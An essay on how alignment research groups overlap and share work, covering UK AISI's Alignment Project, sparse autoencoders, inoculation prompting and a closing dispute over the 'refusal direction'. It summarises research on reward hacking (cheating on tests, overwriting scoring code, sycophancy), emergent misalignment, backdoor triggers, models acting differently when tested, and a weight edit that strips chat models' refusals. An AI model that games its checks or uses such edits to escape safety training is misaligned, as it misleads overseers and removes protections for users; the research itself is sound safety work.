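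The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched a global fund called The Alignment Project in July 2025. The fund's agenda deliberately concentrates on areas that the institute thinks the AI safety community underrates. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* arranges the questions by academic discipline, which should bring in people who wouldn't otherwise have competed to work on the usual alignment problems. Some areas have much more detail than others on subproblems and recent work. The institute says this is not a ranking and mostly reflects where its staff and collaborators have worked so far. Applicants may still prefer the detailed areas, since it's easier to write a proposal when someone else has already broken the problem down.

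This agenda also shows how quickly instructions go out of date. The priorities page still has a note that applications should reopen in summer 2026. UK AISI says on the programme's main page, *The Alignment Project*, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Where the applicants went

The best figures on how people respond to an agenda come from the Alignment Project's first round. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 projects, about one for every 13 applications. The winners work in mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. One winner is LawZero, a nonprofit developing a safe-by-design system, and its grant brings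 new money to an area that Delaney and colleagues had called neglected. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the programme's funders, so companies can support such an area without publishing in it.

The applications were spread across many institutions, with fewer than two per institution on average, but they could still have been concentrated on a few topics. The variety among the winners doesn't rule this out, because the reviewers may have picked 60 different projects from a pool in which hundreds of people proposed the same few things. The institute published no breakdown of the applications by research area.

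Such a breakdown would be unusually valuable because the 740 or so unsuccessful applications describe work that people wanted to do next, whereas catalogues mostly describe finished work. Some of those applicants presumably went ahead with other funding. Publishing only the number of proposals under each heading would show later applicants which topics were crowded without revealing anyone's idea.

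Funders can also ask applicants about overlap directly. UK AISI asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding" in another of its programmes, the Challenge Fund. Applicants know whether they would do the work without the grant, but they usually don't know whether a team at a company or another university is about to do it.

The funders are better placed to notice when two of them are about to pay for the same work, because many of them are connected. Schmidt Sciences commissioned the interpretability paper, runs its own funding call and supports the Alignment Project. Anthropic also supports the project and publishes research directions for outsiders. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, advises the project, and the project's priorities page refers readers to Redwood's list of ideas. Because of these links, a topic may appear on four agendas on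 the judgement of only a few people, and a problem those people overlook could be missing from all four.

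## Sparse autoencoders: an early post that two groups built on

Researchers who post unfinished work can tell others about it sooner than any catalogue could. One of the best-documented cases in alignment is a December 2022 interim report on sparse autoencoders. Two groups took up the method and published within weeks of each other in autumn 2023.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations, one per neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

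The usual explanation is superposition, where a model represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the text, such as being in Arabic script, and the model represents it as a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons. A layer of 512 neurons can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are active at once, they rarely interfere much. Because each neuron takes part in many features, studying one neuron alone reveals little.

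A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. It is a second, smaller network that takes the activations $x$ from one layer of the model and learns to reproduce them by way of a hidden layer, which is usually wider than $x$:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Vc.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry $c_i$ measures how strongly one candidate feature is present, and the matching column of $V$ is that feature's direction. The full set of directions is called a dictionary. Training minimises

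$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i |c_i|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the hidden activations, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each $x$ from only a few features. Without this penalty, a wide hidden layer could reproduce $x$ using meaningless directions. If $\alpha$ is too large, nothing activates. The columns of $V$ have a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking $c$ and enlarging $V$.

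The penalty also tends to make the autoencoder underestimate how strongly features are present. For example, if a single feature has a true strength of 2 and $\alpha = 1$, the autoencoder minimises $(2-c)^2 + c$, which gives $c = 1.5$.

### The interim report

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge wrote the interim report at Conjecture, an AI safety company, after Anthropic published experiments on superposition in toy models. They began with artificial data so that they would know which features the autoencoder should find. They chose 512 random feature directions in a 256-dimensional space, made each data point by adding up a few of them, and trained a sparse autoencoder on this data. To score it, they matched each true direction with the most similar learned one and averaged the similarities.

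The autoencoder found almost all the true features across a nearly tenfold range of penalties and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. This slightly surprised the three researchers and a couple of others they had talked to who were working on the same problem, because an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without finding the directions that generated it.

They then tried a small six-layer language model, whose true features nobody knows. The results looked so different from those from artificial data that they couldn't tell whether they had found real features. They posted the work anyway, so that others could build on it in parallel and give early feedback. They left out their code to save time. In 2023 they added a short set of slides, which they called small and scrappy because they'd had little time for the project.

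The feedback they got was good. The report showed that larger dictionaries needed a larger penalty coefficient, and one reader couldn't see why adding unused entries to a dictionary would have that effect, unless the authors were dividing the penalty by the number of entries. They were. With $m$ entries, their penalty was

$$\frac{\alpha}{m} \sum_i |c_i|,$$

so if the dictionary grew eightfold while the same few features explained each data point, the penalty fell to an eighth. The reply defended this as a practical choice that kept the two settings independent. Sharkey later called it "pretty silly", since it had made good settings harder to find, and recalled that Logan Riggs identified the problem while working on a follow-up paper. The early post therefore exposed the flaw to a careful reader, but it took someone who needed the method to work to get it fixed.

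### Two papers in autumn 2023

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues say in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (September 2023) that they built on the interim report. Sharkey supervised the project and is one of the paper's five authors, so this group was partly continuing the original work with new people. The team had already posted several interim reports of its own, including partial replications of the Conjecture results.

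Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October. Bricken and colleagues write that they had pursued several approaches at once since their toy-model paper, including building models without superposition. They trained models whose neurons mostly activated one at a time, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

They explain why with a small example, in which one neuron is either on or off and four equally likely situations, A to D, are each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly for A and guesses among three words for the others, so the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though there is no superposition.

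This negative result was useful to other groups because the interim report had ended with the remark that models without superposition looked increasingly attractive. Anyone who followed that suggestion could have spent months getting the same result.

Anthropic also found that standard methods for learning dictionaries overfit badly. It settled on sparse autoencoders because they scale to very large datasets and because stronger methods might extract information from the activations that the model can't use. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's team for focusing on the approach when Anthropic was exploring it as only one of several. They call the work by Cunningham's team a "parallel investigation" and say they were excited to see so many findings agree.

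Robert Huben, who also co-wrote the September paper, soon wrote a comparison of the two. Huben believed that each team was pleasantly surprised to learn about the other, but Huben did not know how directly the interim report had influenced Anthropic. The interim report thanks Trenton Bricken for comments, and Bricken was later the first to implement sparse autoencoders in Anthropic's project and argued for using them. Anthropic's paper thanks four of the September paper's five authors for detailed feedback, so the teams knew about each other before Anthropic published.

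The two groups had a common starting point, and some of the people involved had read each other's drafts. One reader of Huben's comparison saw the episode as a sign that the field was in a period of multiple discovery, but that seems too strong, because the multiple discoveries that interested Merton were independent.

### How much of the overlap was waste

The two studies used the same basic method but differed in almost everything else.

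| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | A one-layer model trained for the study |
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream, which carries information between layers | The 512 neurons inside the model's one layer |
| Dictionary size | Twice the number of dimensions in the main comparison | 512 to 131,072 features, with most analysis on 4,096 |
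| Training data | About 7 million activations in one experiment | About 8 billion activations |
| $W$ and $V$ | The same weights, transposed | Separate weights |
| Main evaluation | Automated scores and an editing task | Close study of individual features, and a comparison of two models |

Cunningham and colleagues mostly evaluated features automatically. A language model reads text that activates a feature, describes the feature, and uses the description to predict the feature's activation on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so individual descriptions were often poor. But on average, the features scored well above single neurons, random directions and two standard statistical methods. This advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared by the last one.

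Cunningham's team also tested whether the features were useful for changing what a model does. The model had to complete a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives someone a snack. The correct answer is "Bob". The team edited the activations to make the model respond as though the other person were Vanessa, and needed to change fewer features than with principal component analysis, a standard method.

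Anthropic examined some features much more closely. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the text on which one feature was active and 98% of the text on which that feature was strongly active. The team also trained a second model from a different random start and matched each feature in the first model with the most similar one in the second. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way.

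Both teams concluded that the features were easier to interpret than neurons and affected the model's output in sensible ways. Both also saw one concept split into several features. Cunningham's team found separate features for apostrophes in different contexts, and Anthropic found several for base64, a way of encoding data as text. Anthropic recognised features for German text and title case that Riggs had already reported. It also suggested why many features fire on just one word or word fragment, which Riggs had observed too.

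The two groups duplicated little of each other's work. A one-layer model can't show that a method works in deeper ones, and Bricken and colleagues say that results from other groups' multilayer models made them more confident that their own results would generalise. Cunningham's team worked at a much smaller scale than Anthropic. The groups' disagreement about weights was also informative. Cunningham and colleagues found that using the same weights for $W$ and $V$ did no harm in the residual stream but somewhat worsened results inside layers, where Anthropic was working, so both choices were probably reasonable.

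Anthropic also invited outside researchers to comment, and Nanda deliberately replicated the work on another one-layer model. Many features were again interpretable. The directions for detecting a feature and for reconstructing it had a median similarity of only 0.5, which supports using separate weights for the two in that kind of layer. Nanda found that more than half of the features fired extremely rarely and that nearly all of these detected the same direction, which Nanda couldn't interpret. Anthropic had seen a similar cluster and thought it was an artefact of training the autoencoder. Nanda found the same direction with different random seeds and took this as a sign that it was a real property of the model.

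The clearest waste was in engineering. Since the interim report came without code, other groups had to write their own.

However, as in the earlier invented example, the agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than it looks because they share a method. Both teams used the same penalty, so both would underestimate feature strengths, and comparing their results wouldn't reveal the error. Both also mostly asked whether features were interpretable, and much less whether they were more useful than simpler tools.

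They also shared the premise of superposition, which some researchers now dispute. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread the standard evidence for it. The most famous confusing neuron, in an image model called InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes the confusion to weak interpretability tools and problems with the model's architecture. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises Goodfire's results on language models, where removing the weakest 92% of certain neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Cammarata calls the idea that networks are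 already clean a working hypothesis, but if it is right, the two teams agreed on a method for untangling networks that mostly didn't need it.

Sharkey later estimated that the interim report sped up progress by 0.1 to 4 months, though this is a wide range and a self-assessment. Anthropic was already looking at sparse autoencoders and would probably have reached them without the report, but the September paper seems less likely to have been written without it. The report's main effect may therefore have been to create concurrent work, and in this case the field was better off with two papers than one.

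### Notes from the lab meeting

Conjecture's report was a single post, but some company teams publish unfinished work regularly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates May 2023* (2023) describes its contents as ideas still in development, some of which the interpretability team expected to expand on later, and minor points that the team would probably never turn into a paper. A minor point can still save another group a week, and other researchers would probably never see it if the team didn't post it.

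In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team started a series of updates inspired by Anthropic's. In the first, the team asks readers to treat the contents like ideas a colleague shares at a lab meeting, a comparison Anthropic's updates also use. That first update includes replications and failures as well as promising first steps.

One of the replications tested an idea from Anthropic's January update. During training, some of an autoencoder's features stop activating on any input. Anthropic's 2023 paper used resampling, which periodically resets these dead features to fit inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. The January update instead proposed an extra loss term called ghost grads. DeepMind found that ghost grads worked less well than resampling. Scaling the term by the proportion of dead features made it competitive, but the team saw no strong reason to switch. DeepMind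 also tried some recommendations from Anthropic's February update and adopted only one, a change to an optimiser setting.

Anyone training sparse autoencoders that spring would have had to decide whether to try these suggestions. Testing them took fairly little work, but dozens of groups could each have done it, and DeepMind's note gave them a reason not to. In the same update, the team reported looking for simpler models on which to study sparse autoencoders, but one type was difficult to work with and another was too simple to be a good stand-in for a language model. Researchers seldom write papers about such failures, so the next group with the same idea has no way to know that it has already been tried.

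A more recent exchange began at Anthropic, which in 2026 introduced the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. A LessWrong post then described the R-lens, an improvement for early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combined the R-lens with changes of their own and released the code. Their version brought out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version. All three steps took less than a year, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey did not have to rediscover the R-lens.

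### Google DeepMind's negative result

In 2025 Google DeepMind reported in its second update that sparse autoencoders had failed a practical test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if the method would ever help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, it should already make something possible that was hard before.

They chose to detect harmful intent in a user's request. A classifier had to recognise a harmful request even when the user disguised it with a jailbreak, text meant to get around the model's safety training. It also had to avoid flagging requests that only looked harmful, such as one asking how many words a dangerous-sounding passage contained. The team trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and kept 1,014 for validation. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 examples from different datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises that did not appear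 in training.

The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations. The team compared it with classifiers that could use only one or a few autoencoder features. Most of the results came from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model. Smith and colleagues expected the autoencoder classifiers to do better on the new data, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. Instead, the autoencoder classifiers did worse than the probe on that data.

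| Classifier | On data like the training set | On new datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit the training set | Much worse than the probe |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the probe |

The team checked whether its autoencoders were simply unsuited to conversations. Training them further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the autoencoders' reconstructions also did worse than one on the original activations, which suggests the autoencoders discard some of the relevant information.

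The autoencoder did help the team clean up its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless examples responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. The linear probe also benefited from the clean-up, so the final scores somewhat understate the autoencoder's contribution.

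It isn't clear how much we can learn about sparse autoencoders from this result. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued in the comments that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce classifiers that generalise better. On this view, the experiment tested whether relying on a few understandable concepts helps a classifier, and the failure is better evidence about the limits of interpretability in general than about autoencoders. Smith and colleagues partly agreed, writing that in hindsight they were less sure an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe. But one of them replied to Marks that the large gap was still a bad sign, because the autoencoder had apparently failed to find the right concept.

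Several groups ran similar tests at about the same time, and the overlap affected a decision. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared autoencoder-based classifiers with simple baselines on many datasets, and the autoencoders rarely won. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an informal post about that project, describes how promising results kept disappearing once the team found a strong enough baseline. Apollo Research found that linear probes were also better than autoencoders at detecting deception. But an Anthropic team, using a method that combined information across the whole prompt, reported that autoencoders were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse.

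Smith and colleagues say their classification results were disheartening but wouldn't have made them change direction without other groups' failures on related tasks and the known flaws of the method. DeepMind might have kept going if no other group had run such a test. The studies weren't fully independent, though, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both the DeepMind update and the Kantamneni paper.

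DeepMind gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, at least for a while, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It still recommended the method for exploring puzzling behaviour and encouraged work on its basic flaws. DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2, a large set of trained autoencoders and related tools.

### Whether anyone changed course

There is little evidence that other groups followed. One commenter on DeepMind's post had moved to evaluations and other kinds of work on model internals, but dated the move to their own early experiments. The post probably confirmed a decision they had already made.

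Anthropic kept using the method. Der, Kamath and Thompson (*Circuits Updates*, June 2026) wrote that sparse autoencoders had become a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour. But a normal autoencoder lists features for every word or word fragment, which can mean millions of activations for one transcript. Der and colleagues instead averaged a model's activations over a whole turn of a conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. Using the new features, a language model judge picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time, compared with 95% using ordinary ones. But the judge chose the new features as the better full description of the turn 77% of the time. The researchers were using the autoencoder to explore transcripts, which is roughly the use DeepMind still recommended, so their work doesn't contradict DeepMind's result.

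*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, explains the Google DeepMind team's wider pivot away from reverse engineering. The team had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, both its own and other people's, and it calls on more researchers in companies and universities to make the same change. It recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail. According to Nanda, one influence on this thinking was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

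The later updates reflect the new priorities. Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates* lists five informal posts published within about a week in mid-2026. They cover how models behave when they know they are being tested, AI agents that look for differences between models, which stage of training gives Gemini its safety properties, why filtering the data for that stage can fail, and training on synthetic documents to give a model good traits. The work on Gemini's training gave outsiders information they probably couldn't have produced themselves.

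Anthropic announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team had mainly tried to fully understand models' mechanisms. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved substantially over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully understanding the mechanisms has proved difficult. Newer models also do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. After several incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems, Anthropic also needed to find out why its models had behaved as they did.

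DeepMind's posts probably don't deserve credit for this, since Anthropic had strong reasons of its own. The two teams may now overlap more than before, because both want to understand misbehaviour in current models and there are a limited number of obvious ways to start. That should make regular notes more useful to them, though each team works largely on models the other can't inspect.

### When an early post misleads

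Sharing unfinished results can mislead other groups. The interim report gave very weak evidence that a model with 256 dimensions might represent more than 100,000 features. If that was right, interpreting a large model could cost more than training it. The report included many warnings about this number, but Sharkey felt that many people still read too much into it, and later thought it would have been better to leave out the number or all of the language-model results. Those results were probably poor because the autoencoders hadn't trained for long enough. A group that took the number seriously could have abandoned a workable method.

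Sharkey's regret suggests that authors can post their solid results early and hold back a striking figure until they have checked it, which is more useful than adding further caveats. The finding on artificial data was solid and gave others something to build on. Nobody needed the number to try the method, and it was fragile and easy to repeat without its context. Holding back such figures wouldn't prevent every error. The authors believed that dividing the penalty by the dictionary size was sensible, so they would have done the same in a polished paper several months later.

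Early posting can also draw more groups to one idea. DeepMind thought the field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders, which supports this worry, but the interim report was probably not the main cause. Much of the attention came after the two papers in autumn 2023, one of which came from a leading AI company with an interactive display of thousands of features. If Sharkey's estimate is right, the report drew groups to the idea at most four months sooner.

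A researcher might also hold back for fear of losing credit. In this case the interim report mostly got its credit, since both later papers cite it and Anthropic made a point of acknowledging it. Lesser-known authors may not get the same recognition.

Negative results need to be shared as quickly as promising ones, and they usually aren't. The interim report made the idea public while the work was still incomplete. DeepMind published its comparison with linear probes, a much older and simpler tool, more than two years later. Groups could have run a version of that test by late 2023, when they had working autoencoders and open models to try them on. An early post with the simplest baseline, or a note that nobody had tried one, would have given the next group a better experiment to run than another variation on the method.

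## Inoculation prompting: several groups with the same idea in 2025

Two groups that published papers on inoculation prompting in October 2025 had worked on the technique separately and learned of each other only late in their projects. Unlike the two autumn 2023 papers on sparse autoencoders, their work had no early public post to build on.

### Asking for bad behaviour during training

Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the responses they want. The examples can teach bad habits along with useful skills. Suppose every solution in a dataset of programming problems cheats. One problem asks for a function that doubles a number, with a test that checks whether 4 gives 8, and the solution returns 8 for any input. A model fine-tuned on this data gets better at writing code but also learns to cheat.

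The new technique, inoculation prompting, changes the training prompts but keeps the same solutions. Each prompt explicitly asks for code that passes the given test and fails on everything else. When users later send ordinary prompts without this request, the model cheats less than it would have after normal fine-tuning.

Experiments by both groups suggest the same explanation, according to *Inoculation prompting*, the post that announced their papers. If the request already gets the model to cheat, there is less pressure on the model to adopt cheating as a general habit. A simplified calculation makes this more concrete. Fine-tuning typically minimises $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the response in the example. If the model can only cheat or solve the problem honestly, and $z$ is its log-odds of cheating, each cheating example pushes $z$ up with strength

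$$\frac{d \ln p}{dz} = 1 - p.$$

In an invented example, a model that cheats 2% of the time on ordinary prompts gets a push of 0.98 toward cheating. If asking for cheating raises the rate to 90%, the push falls to 0.10. Part of that smaller push only teaches the model to cheat when asked, which matters less when later prompts don't ask for it.

### Who was working on it

Two 2025 papers share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues did the work for one at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit, and some of them also had posts at University College London, McGill University or the UK AI Security Institute. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, who wrote the other, came from the Anthropic Fellows programme, MATS, the research centre Constellation, Redwood Research and Anthropic.

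*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, by Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, applied a related idea to reinforcement learning, where training rewards a model's own attempts. The model first answers prompts that discourage misbehaviour. Training then treats those answers as responses to prompts that permit misbehaviour, so the model learns to behave well even when it is allowed not to. This reduced four kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy and overwriting the code that scores the model's work. MATS lists the paper among its fellows' research.

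The three papers come from about two independent efforts. Wichers also co-wrote the reinforcement learning paper, and Azarbal and Gillioz advised the Wichers project and co-wrote its paper. No one in Tan's group co-wrote either of the other two papers, though the group thanks Marks, one of the Anthropic researchers on the Wichers paper, for feedback.

All the groups also had the same hint, from the February 2025 paper that introduced emergent misalignment. It showed that fine-tuning a model on code with deliberate security holes can make it misbehave broadly, for example by promoting anti-human views. The same code did not have this effect when the prompts asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Tan and one of Tan's co-authors, Niels Warncke, had worked on that paper, so for them the new project was partly a continuation. Tan and colleagues later re-examined the "educational" models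 and concluded that the educational context had acted as a kind of inoculation.

It isn't clear when either group began. If both took the idea from the February paper, they overlapped for at most eight months.

When the groups learned of each other, they decided it was too late for a merger to make sense, according to a footnote in the announcement. Instead, they released their papers on the same day, and both used the name that Tan's group had proposed. A joint release removes the usual incentive to rush a paper out before a rival. The footnote includes thanks to everyone involved for caring more about the work's effects than about personal credit, which this kind of agreement probably requires.

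The shared name also helps later readers, since one search finds both papers. However, Azarbal's group kept the name recontextualization, and an earlier variant that changes a model's activations instead of its prompts is called preventative steering. The papers cite one another, but someone who searches for only one name could still miss work published under the other two.

### Comparing the experiments

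Tan's group mainly fine-tuned GPT-4.1. In one test, they rewrote the answers to short maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. They then tried to prevent emergent misalignment. The single line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it on three datasets, including one where the model only expressed odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

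Wichers and colleagues used smaller open models and tested whether they would still learn the useful skill. They used four kinds of flawed data: cheating code, restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambience went with a high score, maths conversations in which the user was always right, and Reddit replies that were persuasive but toxic. On the coding data, with two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions after fine-tuning than before, even though every training example cheated. It had probably learned correct syntax and better instruction following from the cheating solutions.

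| | Tan and colleagues | Wichers and colleagues | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of training | Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning | Overlap |
| Models | GPT-4.1, with checks on GPT-4.1-mini and two Qwen 2.5 models | Qwen 2 7B, Mixtral, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B | Complementary |
| Place of the request | System prompt | User's message | Complementary |
| Unwanted behaviour | Language or capitals, emergent misalignment, backdoors, traits passed on through unrelated data | Test cheating, reliance on a false cue, sycophancy, toxicity | Complementary |
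| Irrelevant prompts as a control | Much less effective | Much less effective | Overlap |
| Small changes in wording | Can matter a lot | Can matter a lot | Overlap |
| Useful skills | Narrow task and general benchmarks | Accuracy or quality on each task, the main focus | Mostly complementary |
| Predicting which prompt will work | Accurate descriptions work best | Prompts that elicit the behaviour most tend to work best | Complementary |

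The overlap was mostly useful. Tan's group found that prompts mentioning malice worked better than ones that only mentioned being evil. Wichers's group found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much more effective than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Each group might have dismissed its own finding as a quirk of one model, but together the results suggest that the method itself is brittle.

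The Wichers paper also gave developers a way to choose a prompt before any fine-tuning. They can test how strongly each candidate brings out the bad behaviour and use the strongest. The correlation between a prompt's strength on this test and its later effectiveness was 0.57 for cheating in Mixtral, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for toxicity and 0.90 for the false cue. The test failed on Qwen 2, a base model that hadn't learned to follow instructions, because none of the prompts got it to cheat. Some of the prompts inoculated it anyway, which the simple explanation above doesn't predict.

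Tan's group covered emergent misalignment, which most of the follow-up work then studied. Both groups also checked whether the bad behaviour would come back on request. Tan's group found that a system prompt could bring it back fairly easily. Wichers's group found that inoculation made two of the six models it tested more likely to follow requests for bad behaviour.

Neither group tested reinforcement learning, so their agreement was no help on that question, and Azarbal's paper filled only part of the gap. The two groups also had no dataset in common. If they had met a few months earlier, they could have planned one shared experiment, which might have settled a disagreement they soon had.

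### Conflicting results on mixed data

Wichers's group had also added inoculation prompts to clean data, which contains no examples of misbehavior, and found no significant loss of performance. A reader of *Inoculation prompting* found this hard to believe because, combined with the other results, it seemed to imply that a developer could put a malicious instruction in front of every example, good or bad, and get a well-behaved model by removing the instruction afterwards.

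A member of Tan's group doubted that this would work, because of an experiment on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour. The group had combined 6,000 examples of insecure code that had a trigger in the prompt with 6,000 examples of secure code that had none. A prompt describing an assistant that is malicious only when it sees an unusual token protected the model well, even though it didn't specify the trigger. A prompt describing a malicious assistant, without that condition, was much less effective, presumably because it fitted only half the examples. The group member expected inoculation to weaken on any dataset that was even slightly mixed.

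Wichers replied with the opposite result. Using data with equal numbers of correct and cheating solutions, Wichers had put the same request for cheating before every solution. All three prompts worked well, and the model ended up better at coding than it started. The one prompt Wichers tried on Mixtral also worked. Wichers suggested follow-up experiments to investigate the conflict.

The two results may be compatible. In the backdoor data, a trigger marked every bad example, so the model could learn one rule for prompts with the trigger and another for the rest. In Wichers's data, nothing marked the cheating examples. Honest and cheating solutions appeared under the same request, so their opposite effects on the model would have partly cancelled out. The groups also used different models and measured different things, so this is only one of several possible explanations.

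In the discussion, several readers also worried that training a model to ignore a malicious instruction would teach it to ignore instructions in general. Wichers had checked this in one training run on clean coding data and found no difference, but agreed to test more settings. Wichers later reported in the comments that inoculation on clean data made the model worse at following instructions after training on the Reddit data, though not after training on code, and added this result to a later version of the paper.

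### What later work found

In September 2026, members of the once separate groups published a paper together, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026). Tan and Maxime Riché had worked on one of the 2025 papers, and Gillioz on the other. They and their colleagues studied data in which most responses show both a wanted and an unwanted trait, such as useful technical vocabulary in harmful financial advice. Only 5% of the examples were clean. Their method repeats the clean examples until they make up 25% of training, gives them varied ordinary prompts, and inoculates everything else. Across six combinations of models and traits, this left less of the unwanted trait on ordinary prompts than standard inoculation did, and on average it preserved more of the wanted one.

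Some experiments by Dymkiewicz and colleagues partly support each side of the 2025 disagreement. They replaced up to half of the inoculated bad responses with clean ones but kept the request for bad behaviour in the prompts. On average, the unwanted trait stayed rare on ordinary prompts, which fits Wichers's result. But giving clean examples an ordinary prompt worked better on average than inoculating everything, as Tan's group would have expected. When some of the supposedly clean examples with ordinary prompts contained bad responses, the unwanted trait became much more common. Developers should therefore inoculate any example they aren't sure is clean.

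Tan also helped find a serious weakness in inoculation prompting. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The copies still gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts. A developer who tested only with standard prompts could conclude that inoculation had removed the misalignment when it had partly hidden it. The work extended Tan's 2025 paper, which had already noted that some system prompts could bring the misalignment back.

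In one response, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), Riché, Tan, Kohonen and Warncke replace the prompt with a removable add-on to the model, called an adapter. They first train this adapter to produce the unwanted trait, then keep it fixed while a second adapter learns the task, and remove it before the model is used. To compare this fairly with inoculation prompting, they used Wichers's finding to choose the prompt. Their usual prompts often failed to bring out the bad behaviour, so they wrote ten rephrasings and kept the strongest, a request for a "villainous and wicked advisor".

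Other researchers have since tested inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an independent replication, with four or five training runs per condition, in which learning to cheat for reward made models more broadly misaligned and inoculation prompting reduced this. An attempt in the same study to get a similar effect by first training the model on synthetic documents failed, even though the model seemed to have absorbed the intended belief. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues taught the model a new word at an earlier stage of training and used that word to inoculate it. When the model had two tasks to learn, plain inoculation prompting worked better than this method on ordinary test questions. The two studies went up on LessWrong two minutes apart, so their release was probably coordinated too.

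*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares inoculation prompting with penalties for detected cheating, using a small Qwen model. It comes with two new open-source environments in which models learn to cheat, and *Shallow Beliefs* comes with another.

Anthropic was well placed to adopt the technique because members of its staff had worked on it. The company tested it on cheating that arose naturally during training. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, a January 2026 research note by one of the technique's inventors, describes Anthropic's result as showing that inoculation can prevent the misalignment that results from such cheating. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues later named inoculation prompting among the general methods that AI companies will need, because some cheating will get past other defences. This recommendation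 from Anthropic researchers to the whole industry doesn't establish whether Anthropic trains its released models this way, or since when.

### A dispute over the "refusal direction"

An overlap in April 2024 led to a public argument, although people on the two sides had talked months earlier. One group had posted a way to stop chat models from refusing harmful requests. They compared a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, found a direction that separates the two, and removed it at every layer. If $r$ is that direction, with length 1, and $x$ is a list of activations, the edit is

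$$x' = x - (r \cdot x)\,r.$$

Andy Zou and Dan Hendrycks objected that their representation engineering paper, published in October 2023, had already shown this. In one section of the paper, strengthening a similar direction made a model refuse more often. In a demonstration in the paper's code repository, reversing the sign got a model to comply with a harmful request. They argued that removing a direction is just one case of adding a multiple of it. They also pointed out that the group knew their paper well, and that leaving out such closely related work would normally count as citation misconduct, though they accepted that standards for a blog post are looser.

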